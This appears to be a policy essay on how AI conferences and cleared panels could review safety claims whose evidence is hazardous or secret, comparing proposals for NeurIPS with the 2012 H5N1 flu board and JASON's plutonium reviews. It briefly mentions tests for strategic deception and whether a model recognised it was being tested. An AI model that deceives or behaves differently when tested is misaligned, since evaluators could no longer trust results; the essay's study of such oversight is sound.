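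Journal editors have more room to make exceptions. *Nature* waived its code policy for AlphaFold 3, and *Science* accepted managed access for the toxin study. An author with a dangerous finding can't tell from those two decisions what terms to expect. Journals can also force a retraction or attach a correction. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that machine-learning conferences leave corrections to the authors, though NeurIPS reserves the right to revoke a paper that breaches its Code of Ethics.

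### Who may see hazardous material

Reviewers for the NeurIPS main track may see material that readers never get. Authors can upload up to 100 megabytes of code and data, which the *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) asks reviewers to keep "in strict confidentiality". The handbook encourages authors to publish this material after acceptance but does not require it.

NeurIPS's review safeguards are adequate for a trade secret but not for a weapons test. NeurIPS checks reviewers for conflicts of interest but not for fitness to handle dangerous information. It advises them to run submitted code in an isolated environment, which protects them from the code but does not stop the code from leaking. Reviewers also don't have to read supplementary files, so an author who risks sharing evidence there might gain nothing.

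For every paper it accepts in 2026, ICML publishes the original submission and its supplementary material along with the reviews. Readers can see exactly what the reviewers saw, which makes the reviews easier to judge. But authors cannot show reviewers a hazardous file without agreeing to its publication if the paper is accepted.

The NeurIPS (2026) FAQ describes two relevant exceptions for the Evaluations & Datasets track. Authors may keep some test items private, but the public portion must be the paper's main contribution. They may also restrict a dataset to approved users if this serves the public good, as with sensitive medical records. The approval procedure must be fast, "open to a large section of the public" and certain to last for many years. NeurIPS calls restricting access "an exceptional measure" and says it will check the procedure.

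IBBIS's managed access to the toxin data would probably meet the requirement for lasting access, because Microsoft endowed it. It might not meet the openness requirement, because a committee vets every applicant. The exception seems to suit data that anyone may use after learning the rules. A set of working questions about nerve agents would almost certainly not qualify, because very few people should see it.

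The people who judge a hazardous paper's science also decide whether to accept it. Any reviewer can flag a paper for "safety and security", and an ethics committee then comments on it. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can do so in extreme cases. ICML's *Research Ethics* asks authors to identify the risks of their work and explain their decisions. These procedures deal mainly with the harm a paper might do, so a reviewer who worries that a company has withheld too much evidence has to raise that as an ordinary scientific objection.

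### From checklists to badges

The conferences developed their reproducibility rules for ordinary research. Meta AI's *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility* describes researchers who tried to improve another lab's model and needed some "creative manipulations" to get near its published results. Its author helped introduce the first Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, presented at NeurIPS in 2018.

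NeurIPS adopted the reproducibility checklist for submissions in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Sinha et al.) describes it as part of a programme that also included a code submission policy and a challenge to reproduce published papers. NeurIPS (2021) then drew on the checklist, sometimes word for word, for a broader one that also covers ethics.

A checklist records what authors say about their own work, while badges from the Association for Computing Machinery show whether someone else has examined the material and whether it is public.

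### The three-tier proposal

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS apply a similar system to safety claims. The proposal covers claims that a frontier model is safe enough, below a threshold or adequately protected, if governments or buyers are likely to rely on them. A model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The proposal also covers papers on smaller models that report any test of weapons uplift, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception.

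The definition needs some revision. It exempts scores that authors report without drawing a conclusion about safety, but it covers any paper with one of those four tests, whatever the paper concludes. If a student published a small model's hacking score without comment, the paper would seem to be both exempt and covered.

Authors of a covered paper would submit a claim inventory. For each safety claim, they would list the evidence a reader needs, say how much of it they will disclose and explain what their choices leave uncertain. They would also write a scope statement with four parts:

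- which version of the model they tested, and whether its refusals were on
- whether they tested it offline or in live use
- which other components were running, such as monitoring or human oversight
- what could make the result misleading, such as errors by an AI grader

The inventory would place each claim in one of three tiers. Public disclosure is the default.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
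|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or substitutes, and model version | Full ordinary conclusions |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is feasible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, and a public summary with reasons for redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim, and the reasons nobody can check it | Background only, not a verdict that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

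The restricted tier makes right-scaling a publication rule. Authors could still mention a test that nobody is allowed to check, but they could not use it to argue that a model is safe. NeurIPS would not accept a paper as an empirical safety paper if its main result depended on such a test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose introducing the scheme over three years. In the first year, NeurIPS would add five questions to its checklist. Most authors would need minutes to answer that they make no safety claims, while the rest might need several hours. In the second year, a confidential panel of five to seven people would review controlled evidence for at most five papers, in a secure environment run by an organisation such as AISI or METR. The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words with each paper.

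From the third year, accepted papers would carry one of three labels: "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim". Reviewers could challenge the authors' choice of tier. Authors who asked for confidential review without a good-faith reason would risk rejection. The panel could also decide that supposedly hazardous material was safe to publish.

### A worked example on weapons uplift

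The proposal's appendix applies the scheme to an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The paper's authors have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they list three claims:

- **Controlled:** the model does not exceed "medium uplift" on 2,400 private prompts about weapons of mass destruction.
- **Public:** the training raised its refusal rate on a public set of harmful prompts from 71 to 94 per cent. (The appendix calls this a reduction, evidently by mistake.)
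- **Restricted:** 90 days of monitoring suggested that incidents were not escalating. The authors offer this as context, not as a reason to release the model.

The imaginary panel finds the uplift claim "adequately supported within the stated scope" and notes three gaps, which the paper's public summary calls minor. The AI judge that scored the answers disagreed with most human graders on about 8 per cent of a 200-prompt sample. The testers did not give the model the software it would need to act as an agent, and nobody checked whether it had recognised the test.

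The grading error may be large enough to overturn the claim. Suppose the threshold is dangerous help on 5 per cent of the 2,400 prompts, and the judge finds such help on 2 per cent, or 48. If the judge is wrong on 8 per cent of the prompts, it has made 192 mistakes. At most 48 of these can be false alarms, because it flagged only 48 answers, so it must have missed at least 144 dangerous ones. That is 6 per cent of the prompts, which is above the threshold. The panel would have to rule out this possibility before approving the claim.

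A more basic problem with the example is that the test can't measure uplift, because that requires a comparison group and the test has no human participants. A set of prompts can show how often the model gives dangerous answers, but not how much those answers help anyone. Even with access to every file, a good panel would have made the authors claim less.

If nobody could check the weapons test, the authors could say only that they had run it and perhaps that it had influenced their decisions. They could not claim, as their title does, that the model was below the threshold, so they would have to change the title. They would be left with a much smaller result, the refusal rate on public prompts.

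This treatment is right for reassuring claims but too harsh on warnings. Suppose a company concludes from secret tests that a model can help design a new pathogen. The restricted tier would prevent the company from presenting that as an established finding, just as it would for a claim of safety. Yet a false warning usually wastes time and money, while a false reassurance could lead to deaths. Anthropic followed this logic when it treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities without being certain that it did. NeurIPS could accept warnings that nobody can check, provided they are clearly marked as such, and reject reassurances that nobody can check.

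### Would companies stop submitting?

Stricter rules might drive companies away from conferences, since they can publish on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit to NeurIPS because peer review gives their work a standing that corporate reports lack, and that regulators notice the difference. They add that readers would learn something if a company could not satisfy even a confidential reviewer.

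The prestige of NeurIPS is an incentive for research on methods, but a much weaker one for claims about particular models, which companies already publish mainly in system cards and risk reports. Anthropic, for example, announced what Mythos Preview could do without a conference. Conference review is also too slow to influence a release. NeurIPS required full papers by 6 May 2026 and announced its decisions on 24 September, 20 weeks later.

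A company might delete the sentence that calls its model safe, submit the rest of the paper, and put the claim in a system card that cites the paper. This would keep an unsupported claim out of the conference's proceedings, which is worthwhile, but the public would still see the claim elsewhere. The scheme would probably drive away few important safety claims, mainly because few are submitted to conferences.

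Universities might bear more of the burden. Their researchers often test public models with public prompts, so most of their claims would fit the public tier, but they would still have to complete an inventory for each claim.

### Can the panel be independent?

Few people understand both AI evaluation and weapons, and many of them have worked with the AI companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose fixed three-year terms for members and logs of who opened which file. Academic members could not have received money from a frontier AI company in the previous two years, and anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the previous five years would have to step aside.

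These rules are sensible, but the proposal is inconsistent about who may serve on the panel. The main text limits it to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes. The appendix also admits people from organisations such as METR, as long as no single frontier company provides most of their funding. That condition does not address METR's reliance on companies for access to their models, and the appendix suggests METR or a similar evaluator as the host for claims about autonomous hacking. Authors could ask for a different host if they saw a conflict of interest, but the proposal does not give critics of the paper the same right.

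The panel would receive the evidence without the authors' names, so members might not know about conflicts of interest that should make them step aside. The host knows who the authors are and could check for conflicts instead. Panel members could probably still guess the company from the model the paper tested.

The panel's time may be as scarce as its independence. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the panel would spend 40 to 60 hours on each paper. If its members divided up the 2,400 prompts in the example and spent all 60 hours reading them, they would have 90 seconds for each prompt and no time to read the answers, question the authors or try better prompts. A panel on this budget could check a sample of the grading and notice a missing comparison group. It could not find out whether the testers had drawn out the model's full capability, which matters most for a claim that the model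 cannot do something.

### Labels that look like certificates

Vishwarupe and colleagues stress that NeurIPS would certify only how far others had been able to check a paper's evidence, not that a model is safe. But many people would see the label "Confidentially Reviewed" without reading the panel's statement. The label sounds like approval and does not include what the panel reviewed or concluded.

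The Frontier-7B paper shows how this could mislead people. The panel approved one claim about one version of the model, under conditions that excluded the tools a real attacker might use. A company could then cite a peer-reviewed paper titled "Below Critical Capability Threshold", with a label stating that experts had looked at the evidence. The title and label would both be accurate, but a hurried official could easily take them to mean the model was safe.

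The paper also contains one claim from each tier, and the proposal does not explain which of the three labels the paper should carry. NeurIPS could solve both problems by labelling claims instead of papers. For example, it could print "A panel checked this test of version 3.2.1, without agent tools" beside the uplift claim. This would need more space than a badge but would be harder to misuse.

### What the venues have adopted

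No venue appears to have adopted the claim inventory, the tiers or the panel. NeurIPS had little chance to do so for 2026, because its submission deadline fell in the same month the proposal appeared.

However, reviewers can already apply a mild form of right-scaling. Under the NeurIPS checklist guidelines, "[c]laims in the paper should match theoretical and experimental results", and authors must state their important assumptions and limitations. The checklist also calls for error bars, which is close to one of the five questions that Vishwarupe and colleagues want to add. A reviewer who reads that a model is "below threshold" based on a secret test could cite these rules and ask for a weaker claim, but reviewers still lack a safe way to look at the test.

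### Refutations when the evidence is closed

Peer review misses mistakes even when everything is public, so Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the main conferences create a track for "Refutations and Critiques". It would publish peer-reviewed papers that correct earlier ones, and link each to the paper it criticises. They argue that critics now often resort to blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks the criticism and an author can ignore it until people lose interest.

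Reviewers in this track would look for rigorous criticism of a paper's central claims and reject quibbles over details. The criticised authors could reply, partly because refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one team that attacked a defence against manipulated images and later revised its claims after finding errors in its own experiments.

To show what a submission might look like, they wrote a critique of a paper from ICLR 2025, using the paper's own evidence and further experiments with its code. A critic of a secret weapons test would have no code to run, but could still do several things:

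- The critic could reanalyse the published figures, as the blog flyingpenguin did with Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits.
- If the model is available, the critic could test the claim again with new questions. The company might object that the new test differs from the original, and nobody outside could settle the argument.
- The critic could show that the claim is too vague to test. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's complaint that the creators of a privacy method called InstaHide never defined "private", so nobody could prove that they had broken it. A company that says a model is "below threshold" without saying what would change its mind is open to the same criticism.

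Some errors, such as the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey, would stay hidden from any outside critic. The right of reply could also favour the company, which could answer a critique by citing results that only it can see. The track's reviewers should then treat the reply like any other restricted claim and give it little weight unless someone independent has checked it.

NeurIPS has made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track for 2026, on an experimental basis. Papers must first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and their authors then present them at the conference in Sydney, which opens on 6 December. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explains that researchers had little reason to do reproducibility studies because the field rewards novelty. The track is open to both successful and failed reproductions.

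NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* will be of limited use for checking claims whose evidence is withheld. It allows submissions to examine papers from leading machine-learning conferences and journals since 2025, which seems to exclude system cards and risk reports. The Evaluations & Datasets track may suit a critique of a company's own report better, because it invites "rigorous reproduction, auditing, and stress-testing of prior evaluations" without that restriction.

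The two proposals would work better together. If a company had shown its files to a confidential panel, the host could keep them and later check a critic's specific objection, for example by regrading 50 answers that the critic suspects the AI judge misgraded. The critic would never need to see the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention later access for qualified researchers in their worked example but leave the procedure blank.

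## The 2012 bird flu papers and the board that reviewed them

The confidential panel proposed for NeurIPS would judge hazardous evidence for readers who are not allowed to see it. Biologists tried something similar in 2011 and 2012, when a US government board reviewed two unpublished studies of bird flu. The board first advised the journals to leave out the methods, but a few months later it advised them to publish almost everything.

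The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for Congress, cites 604 human cases and 357 deaths confirmed by the World Health Organization (WHO) by May 2012. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a form of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups.

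### From submission to publication

In October 2011 Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's submitted one to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish them. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) collects official statements that cover much of what followed.

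- **20 December 2011:** NIH announced the board's advice to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.
- **20 January 2012:** The authors and other flu researchers paused this kind of work for 60 days. The pause eventually lasted about a year.
- **16–17 February:** A WHO meeting of 22 people in Geneva favoured full publication after a delay.
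- **29–30 March:** The board met in private to review revised versions of both papers and hear a secret briefing, and reversed its advice.
- **2 May and 22 June:** *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper, and *Science* published Fouchier's seven weeks later.

The journals did not have to follow this advice. Gottron and Shea note that the health department had no authority over publishers and had already failed to persuade a publisher over an earlier paper. Both journals still waited. *Nature* also commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication.

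The board voted on several questions, and its public statements did not report all the results.

| Review | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2011 | Should the journals publish either paper in full? | Unanimously no | Board members' article, 31 January 2012 |
| Autumn 2011 | Should they publish versions without key details? | Yes, by a split vote | Acting chair's testimony, 26 April 2012 |
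| March 2012 | Should *Nature* publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full? | Unanimously yes | Board's statement and report |
| March 2012 | Should *Science* publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions? | Yes, by 12 votes to 6 | Board's statement and report |

The second result is that the board disagreed about the remedy. *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (Keim, 2012), by the geneticist who was the board's acting chair, reports the disagreement but does not say how many members were in the minority or what they wanted. The members' article in January had mentioned only the unanimous vote, so its readers could not have known about the disagreement.

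The fourth result came with a condition. NSABB's short public statement (2012) recommended communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's revised paper. NSABB's longer *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) adds "but not as currently written". The board wanted several scientific points clarified first, and wanted nothing added that would help someone make a more dangerous virus. The vote was also closer than it looks, because the board would have tied if three of the twelve had changed their minds.

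### Why partial publication failed

The board intended health officials who monitor flu and scientists who study it to receive the methods privately. In December, the government said it was working on a secure way to share them.

Such a system would need someone to hold the information, decide who qualified for it, send it securely to many countries and keep it confidential afterwards. Participants at the WHO meeting in February saw no way to arrange this quickly and agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. They also thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details, because the methods were not new. If so, even a perfect system would have kept the information only from less skilled people.

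Many of the participants had reasons to prefer publication. They included the lead researchers, the journals and the funders, according to Infection Control Today's *Public Health Flu Experts Agree H5N1 Research Critical Extend Delay*. But members of the US board later described the same practical problem. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, said in GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that officials had told the board in March legal and security obstacles made selective sharing impossible. Another member, Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international channel for such sharing and no agency willing to take it on.

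Restricting publication created a need to share the methods privately, but export law made that especially difficult. The United States restricts the export of information that could help someone make weapons, but normally exempts basic research because scientists share it openly. When the two groups reluctantly agreed to limit distribution, they lost that exemption. Sending the methods to a colleague abroad, or showing them to a foreign student in an American laboratory, could then require a licence.

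This problem affected the board's own March meeting. GBH reports that the organisers needed American and Dutch export licences before international experts could read the revised papers. The experts read printed copies and had to return them.

Dutch export controls delayed Fouchier's paper even after the board had approved it. In April, Fouchier said these controls were the reason he had not sent *Science* the revised version. Once the journal formally received the paper, it would have a constitutional right to publish it, which the Dutch government wanted to prevent. Fouchier and his lawyers argued that his work was exempt as basic research. Charatsis finds in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that the scope of this exemption is contentious in both Europe and the United States.

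Withholding the methods could also have made it harder to prepare for a pandemic. Under an international agreement adopted in 2011, countries share flu viruses and expect to share in the benefits of research on them. Gottron and Shea explain that some of these countries might have seen restricted results as a breach of the agreement and become less willing to send samples.

After the episode, *Nature*'s editors said they would not consider removing key details or limiting access in future, while *Science*'s editors supported an international system for sharing such details with people who needed to know them. *Science* later accepted such an arrangement for the redesigned toxins, with IBBIS ready to hold the data and vet applicants. When the board recommended withholding the flu methods in 2011, no organisation had agreed to do that work.

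### What the board was asked and what it saw

The government asked the board to assess how the papers could be misused, weigh the risks and benefits of publishing them, and recommend how much to publish. The journals' peer reviewers were responsible for judging whether the experiments were sound.

In practice, the board had to judge some of the science. The majority thought that neither revised paper would enable misuse in the near term. The minority thought Fouchier's would, partly because they took the virus he described more seriously. Keim told senators that some of the data were less than definitive. Eighteen members had read the same paper and questioned Fouchier, but they disagreed about what the results meant as well as how much risk to accept.

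The board could have up to 25 voting members, and 22 signed the January article. Most worked at universities. The others included Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge, and people from a biodefence institute, a health charity and a medical technology company. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* also lists 15 federal agencies and departments as non-voting members.

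The board was well qualified, but it depended on NIH for support. An NIH office set the agenda and chose the speakers for the March meeting, although NIH had funded both studies and had an interest in the outcome.

In March the members read both revised papers in full and talked to the authors. They also heard from public health officials, journal editors and security experts, and saw unpublished data on the spread of the virus. They had far less evidence on how likely anyone was to misuse the papers, and for that they relied heavily on a classified briefing by officials from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center.

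Keim described the briefing at a hearing on 26 April (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012). It was held at the "secret" level, but the information behind it was classified higher. The members could not examine the data or the assumptions, and most of them "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". Keim thought the briefing had greatly influenced the decision.

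The board had heard a confident conclusion on this point without seeing the evidence, which put it in much the same position as the public. Keim suggested that such briefings may be unavoidable. The government could have reduced the problem by clearing two or three members to question the analysts and tell their colleagues whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

### How the board explained its reversal

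The board gave two reasons in its short statement: the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and new evidence suggested that understanding specific mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* pointed out that the board did not elaborate on the new evidence. According to the longer report, the evidence concerned the spread and natural evolution of the virus. The report also cites a worry that redaction would damage international cooperation. Gottron and Shea note that the board never said how much weight it gave each factor.

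The report also gives the minority's reasons, which makes the majority's case easier to judge. The six dissenters doubted that the mutation data would soon help anyone, because existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Thomas Inglesby, then director of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's biosecurity centre, argued similarly at the Senate hearing that officials would cull infected flocks whatever mutations they found. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases, replied that research often becomes useful only as knowledge accumulates. His argument is a good reason to do such research, but a weaker reason to publish the methods immediately.

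Outside the report, board members gave reasons for their votes that it had mentioned only in part or not at all. Keim testified that the briefing gave many of them the impression that publication would add little to the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have undesirable political consequences. Imperiale said that without a sharing system, the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The report calls for such a system but does not say that the lack of one changed anyone's vote.

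If the revised papers posed little danger, the board was right to approve them whether or not a sharing system existed. But if members approved them mainly because nobody could share the methods privately, the papers might still have been dangerous, and the board might have advised against publication had a working system existed. The vote count doesn't show how many members relied on each reason.

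Full publication allowed other scientists to read the papers and decide whether the majority had underestimated the danger, which they could not have done if the journals had followed the board's first recommendation. But the intelligence assessment remained secret, so nobody outside the government could check that part of the board's reasoning.

### Criticism from inside the board

On 12 April Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board who had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's, sent NIH a six-page letter about the March meeting. The letter later leaked. Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, reports his complaint that the meeting was stacked in favour of full publication. According to an extract read at the Senate hearing, Osterholm thought the process had been less about analysing risks and benefits than about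 "how to get out of this difficult situation".

Keim agreed that the witness list was biased. The main speakers were the two lead researchers, who wanted their work published, and a third scientist who had collaborated with both groups. But Keim did not think this had misled the board, because its members were used to challenging other scientists' work and had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours.

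That is a fair defence of how the board handled the experiments, but it is less convincing on the benefits of publication, because the members had to predict how useful the results would be to health officials around the world. Inviting a speaker to argue against publication would have addressed much of Osterholm's objection.

NIH rejected the charge. Fauci told the senators that he trusted the intelligence assessment and that Osterholm had not named anyone he wanted to add to the agenda. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports a point-by-point reply in which an NIH official, Amy Patterson, attributed some of Osterholm's claims to misunderstandings and wrote that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. Osterholm heads CIDRAP, the research centre that published this account. Patterson's reply about the agenda does not answer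 the criticism of the briefing, because objecting to the speakers earlier would not have given members access to the underlying intelligence.

Keim's main regret was that the review started so late. The board received the papers on a tight schedule, after the experiments were finished and the researchers were ready to publish. Gottron and Shea report that NIH did not recognise the potential for misuse until the groups submitted their manuscripts.

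A federal policy issued at the end of March 2012 required agencies to look for such risks when funding research and while it was under way. NIH checked 381 outside projects that used the listed germs and toxins and marked ten for special attention. Agencies could still ask researchers to leave details out of a paper. But the policy did not create the system the board had requested for sharing those details, so the next request for redaction could have failed for the same reason.

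## JASON and the design of a cleared panel for AI tests

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government, has far more experience with secret evidence than the biosecurity board had, and it chooses its own members. It has also returned several times since 2004 to the question of how long the plutonium in nuclear weapons will last, so outsiders can compare its answers over two decades.

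### How JASON works

About 20 physicists founded JASON in January 1960. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes 30 to 40 members with top-secret clearances who meet for six weeks each summer in California. Government agencies pay for the studies and bring the questions, which must be specific and technical. JASON does not advise on policy. Its members see their job as checking research that cannot go out for ordinary peer review. They think this is needed because the government scientists who do the research work in small, isolated groups and can lose touch with reality.

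JASON's own managers invite new members, who may stay as long as they like. In the early 2000s the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which supplied nearly half the budget, told JASON to admit three people. JASON refused, DARPA withdrew its funding, and a more senior Pentagon office took over as sponsor.

JASON chose its own members, but its funding was not secure. In 2019 the Pentagon tried to end the group's contract, which cost about $7 million a year, according to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*. After members of Congress objected, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, stepped in. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* reports that Congress then ordered the Pentagon to keep using the group, and moved to provide $3 million for overheads when the Pentagon requested nothing.

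The agency that commissions a study largely controls who may read it. Half to three-quarters of the studies are secret, by Finkbeiner's count.

### The laboratories' claim about plutonium

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. Conventional explosives compress it to start a chain reaction, and in a hydrogen bomb the energy from this first stage, called the primary, sets off the second. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that the second stage fails completely if the primary produces too little energy. Plutonium's radioactivity slowly damages its structure, so an old pit might not work. The government needed to know how long pits last to decide how soon it would have to make new ones.

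According to Arms Control Wonk (2006), Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design the weapons, spent five years on secret studies of how long the pits would last. In November 2006 NNSA announced their conclusion that most pits in most types of weapon would last at least 85 years. The laboratories were judging their own designs, and nobody could settle the question by detonating an old weapon because the United States had stopped test explosions in 1992.

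NNSA had asked JASON to review the work. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public version of JASON's report, lists the six questions NNSA set. Four were about whether the laboratories were studying the right properties of plutonium with adequate experiments and simulations. The fifth was about whether the lifetime for each weapon was scientifically valid, and the last was about where more work was needed.

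JASON held its first briefings in July 2004 and answered the four questions about methods in earlier, secret reports. It did not hear most of the lifetime estimates until June 2006. The laboratories therefore had time to act on JASON's criticisms before finishing their work, and Hemley and colleagues write that they did.

### How JASON tested the estimates

The laboratories had three kinds of evidence:

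- **Old test explosions:** The government had exploded weapons with pits of various ages and measured some critical quantities to within 1 to 3 per cent. JASON held a separate meeting on the statistics and concluded that the laboratories had learned all they could from these data.
- **Measurements of plutonium:** The laboratories studied old plutonium and also samples spiked with a faster-decaying form, which age quickly. JASON examined whether the spiked samples were a fair substitute and found similar changes in density and strength.
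- **Simulations:** The laboratories varied the properties of plutonium in a computer model of the primary to see how its performance changed.

They estimated pit lifetimes from this evidence by comparing margin with uncertainty. The margin is how far a weapon's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs, and the uncertainty is how far that estimate could be wrong. A pit reaches the end of its life when the margin shrinks to the size of the uncertainty.

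Suppose a weapon starts with a margin of 10 units and an uncertainty of 4, and aging removes 0.05 units of margin a year. Its pit lasts (10 − 4) / 0.05, or 120 years. In a second weapon with identical plutonium but a starting margin of 5, the pit lasts only 20 years. This is why JASON concluded that aging mattered less than managing the margins, which the government can increase, for example by changing the gas that boosts the explosion.

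The rate of aging is also uncertain. If it could be wrong by 0.02 units a year, the first pit lasts 86 years if the analyst adds the two uncertainties, or 109 years if the analyst treats them as independent errors and takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Hemley and colleagues warned that such choices change the answer for weapons with low margins. A reviewer who saw only the final lifetimes could not have spotted the problem.

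JASON also found a gap in the evidence on the strength of aged plutonium. The laboratories had measured its strength under slow deformation, but an exploding weapon deforms plutonium extremely fast, and JASON could not tell how relevant the slow measurements were.

JASON judged the laboratories' framework valid and found that most types of primary would last more than 100 years and that the others had clear remedies. Its most urgent recommendation was further peer review of several weapon types within weeks, which the laboratories had largely completed by the time the public version appeared. It also recommended years of further work on artificially aged plutonium.

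JASON's figure of 100 years and the laboratories' figure of 85 are both minimum pit lifetimes, so they do not conflict, but the public text does not explain the difference. The higher figure is some evidence of JASON's independence, because it made new pits less urgent when JASON's sponsor was considering proposals to make them.

### What outsiders could judge

The public version names 13 authors and gives the questions, the dates of the briefings and the method. Physicists without clearances could also check some of the reasoning. For example, radiation makes some metals swell as tiny holes form inside them. JASON reported no such swelling in aged plutonium and explained why it expected none. In metals that swell, an atom knocked out of place adds more volume than the gap it leaves takes away. Calculations for this form of plutonium gave the opposite result.

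Outsiders could not recalculate any lifetime because the margins and uncertainties remained secret. The public version also omits how many weapon types fell short of 100 years and whether any member disagreed.

### Later findings

In 2012 Livermore found that plutonium would develop no unexpected aging problems for at least 150 years, according to Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*. Two years later the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, told lawmakers that the country needed new weapon cores, or pits, partly because of aging. The basis for this concern was secret, so the public could not tell whether Hagel knew of a new problem.

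Congress later asked for another JASON assessment. NNSA (2020) explained that the request was too broad for one summer, so the agency, JASON and Senate staff agreed to start with a short letter. In that November 2019 letter, JASON reported no impending problem, but it warned that the simulations might be unreliable for very old pits and complained that the laboratories had not given aging studies enough priority over the past decade. It also urged the government to restart pit production as quickly as possible. Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that NNSA later used the letter as part of its case for new production.

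JASON completed a full new study in March 2026. Its summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), concludes that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes do not cast doubt on how the weapons perform now. The summary gives no lifetime in years, so readers cannot tell whether JASON still stands by its earlier figure of 100 years.

The summary of NNSA's new plutonium life study describes aging effects that scientists began to see only after 2010, and says updated assessments are expected by 2030. *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, therefore goes too far in saying the study shows little if any change since 2006. Still, all three JASON reviews found no immediate danger, and the later two reported new effects that complicated the first one's reassuring answer. A panel that was only defending its earlier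 work would probably have played down these effects.

### Weaknesses of the model

A sponsor can keep even harmless findings from the public. When NNSA first released JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) in July, it had removed all the findings and recommendations from a two-page summary already marked "unclassified". It cited the legal exemption for internal government deliberations, not the one for secrets. About three weeks later, in response to freedom of information requests, it released the summary with the text restored. It still withholds the full report, although Congress commissioned the study.

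Sponsors also choose the questions JASON studies. In 2006 NNSA asked whether the laboratories' estimates of pit lifetimes were sound, but not whether the country needed new pits. Letting sponsors choose keeps JASON out of politics, but the panel may never examine a claim that its sponsors would rather leave alone, as may have happened with Hagel's.

Members may come to share their sponsors' outlook. Finkbeiner reports that an incoming head had served for 14 years, which was still below the median length of service. Long-serving members know a programme's history, but they have also worked with the same officials for years, and the group depends on repeat customers. Still, JASON has often given unwelcome answers. POGO recounts that a State Department official paid it $20,000 to review a proposed "hafnium bomb", which supporters said would fit a small nuclear weapon's power into a hand grenade.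 JASON found fatal flaws in the proposal, and Congress ended the programme.

The public still has to trust people rather than data, sometimes without knowing who those people are. In 2019, only JASON's chair and vice-chair publicly acknowledged their membership, according to POGO. The 2026 summary names no authors.

### Secret AI tests without a known panel

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models partly in classified settings. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may provide versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and that evaluators from across the government may take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. These evaluators may catch CAISI's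 mistakes, but they work for the same government.

A separate process covers hacking. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Companies may voluntarily let the government test these models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners.

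The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside validation. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) adds that the order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and does not require an unclassified summary for Congress.

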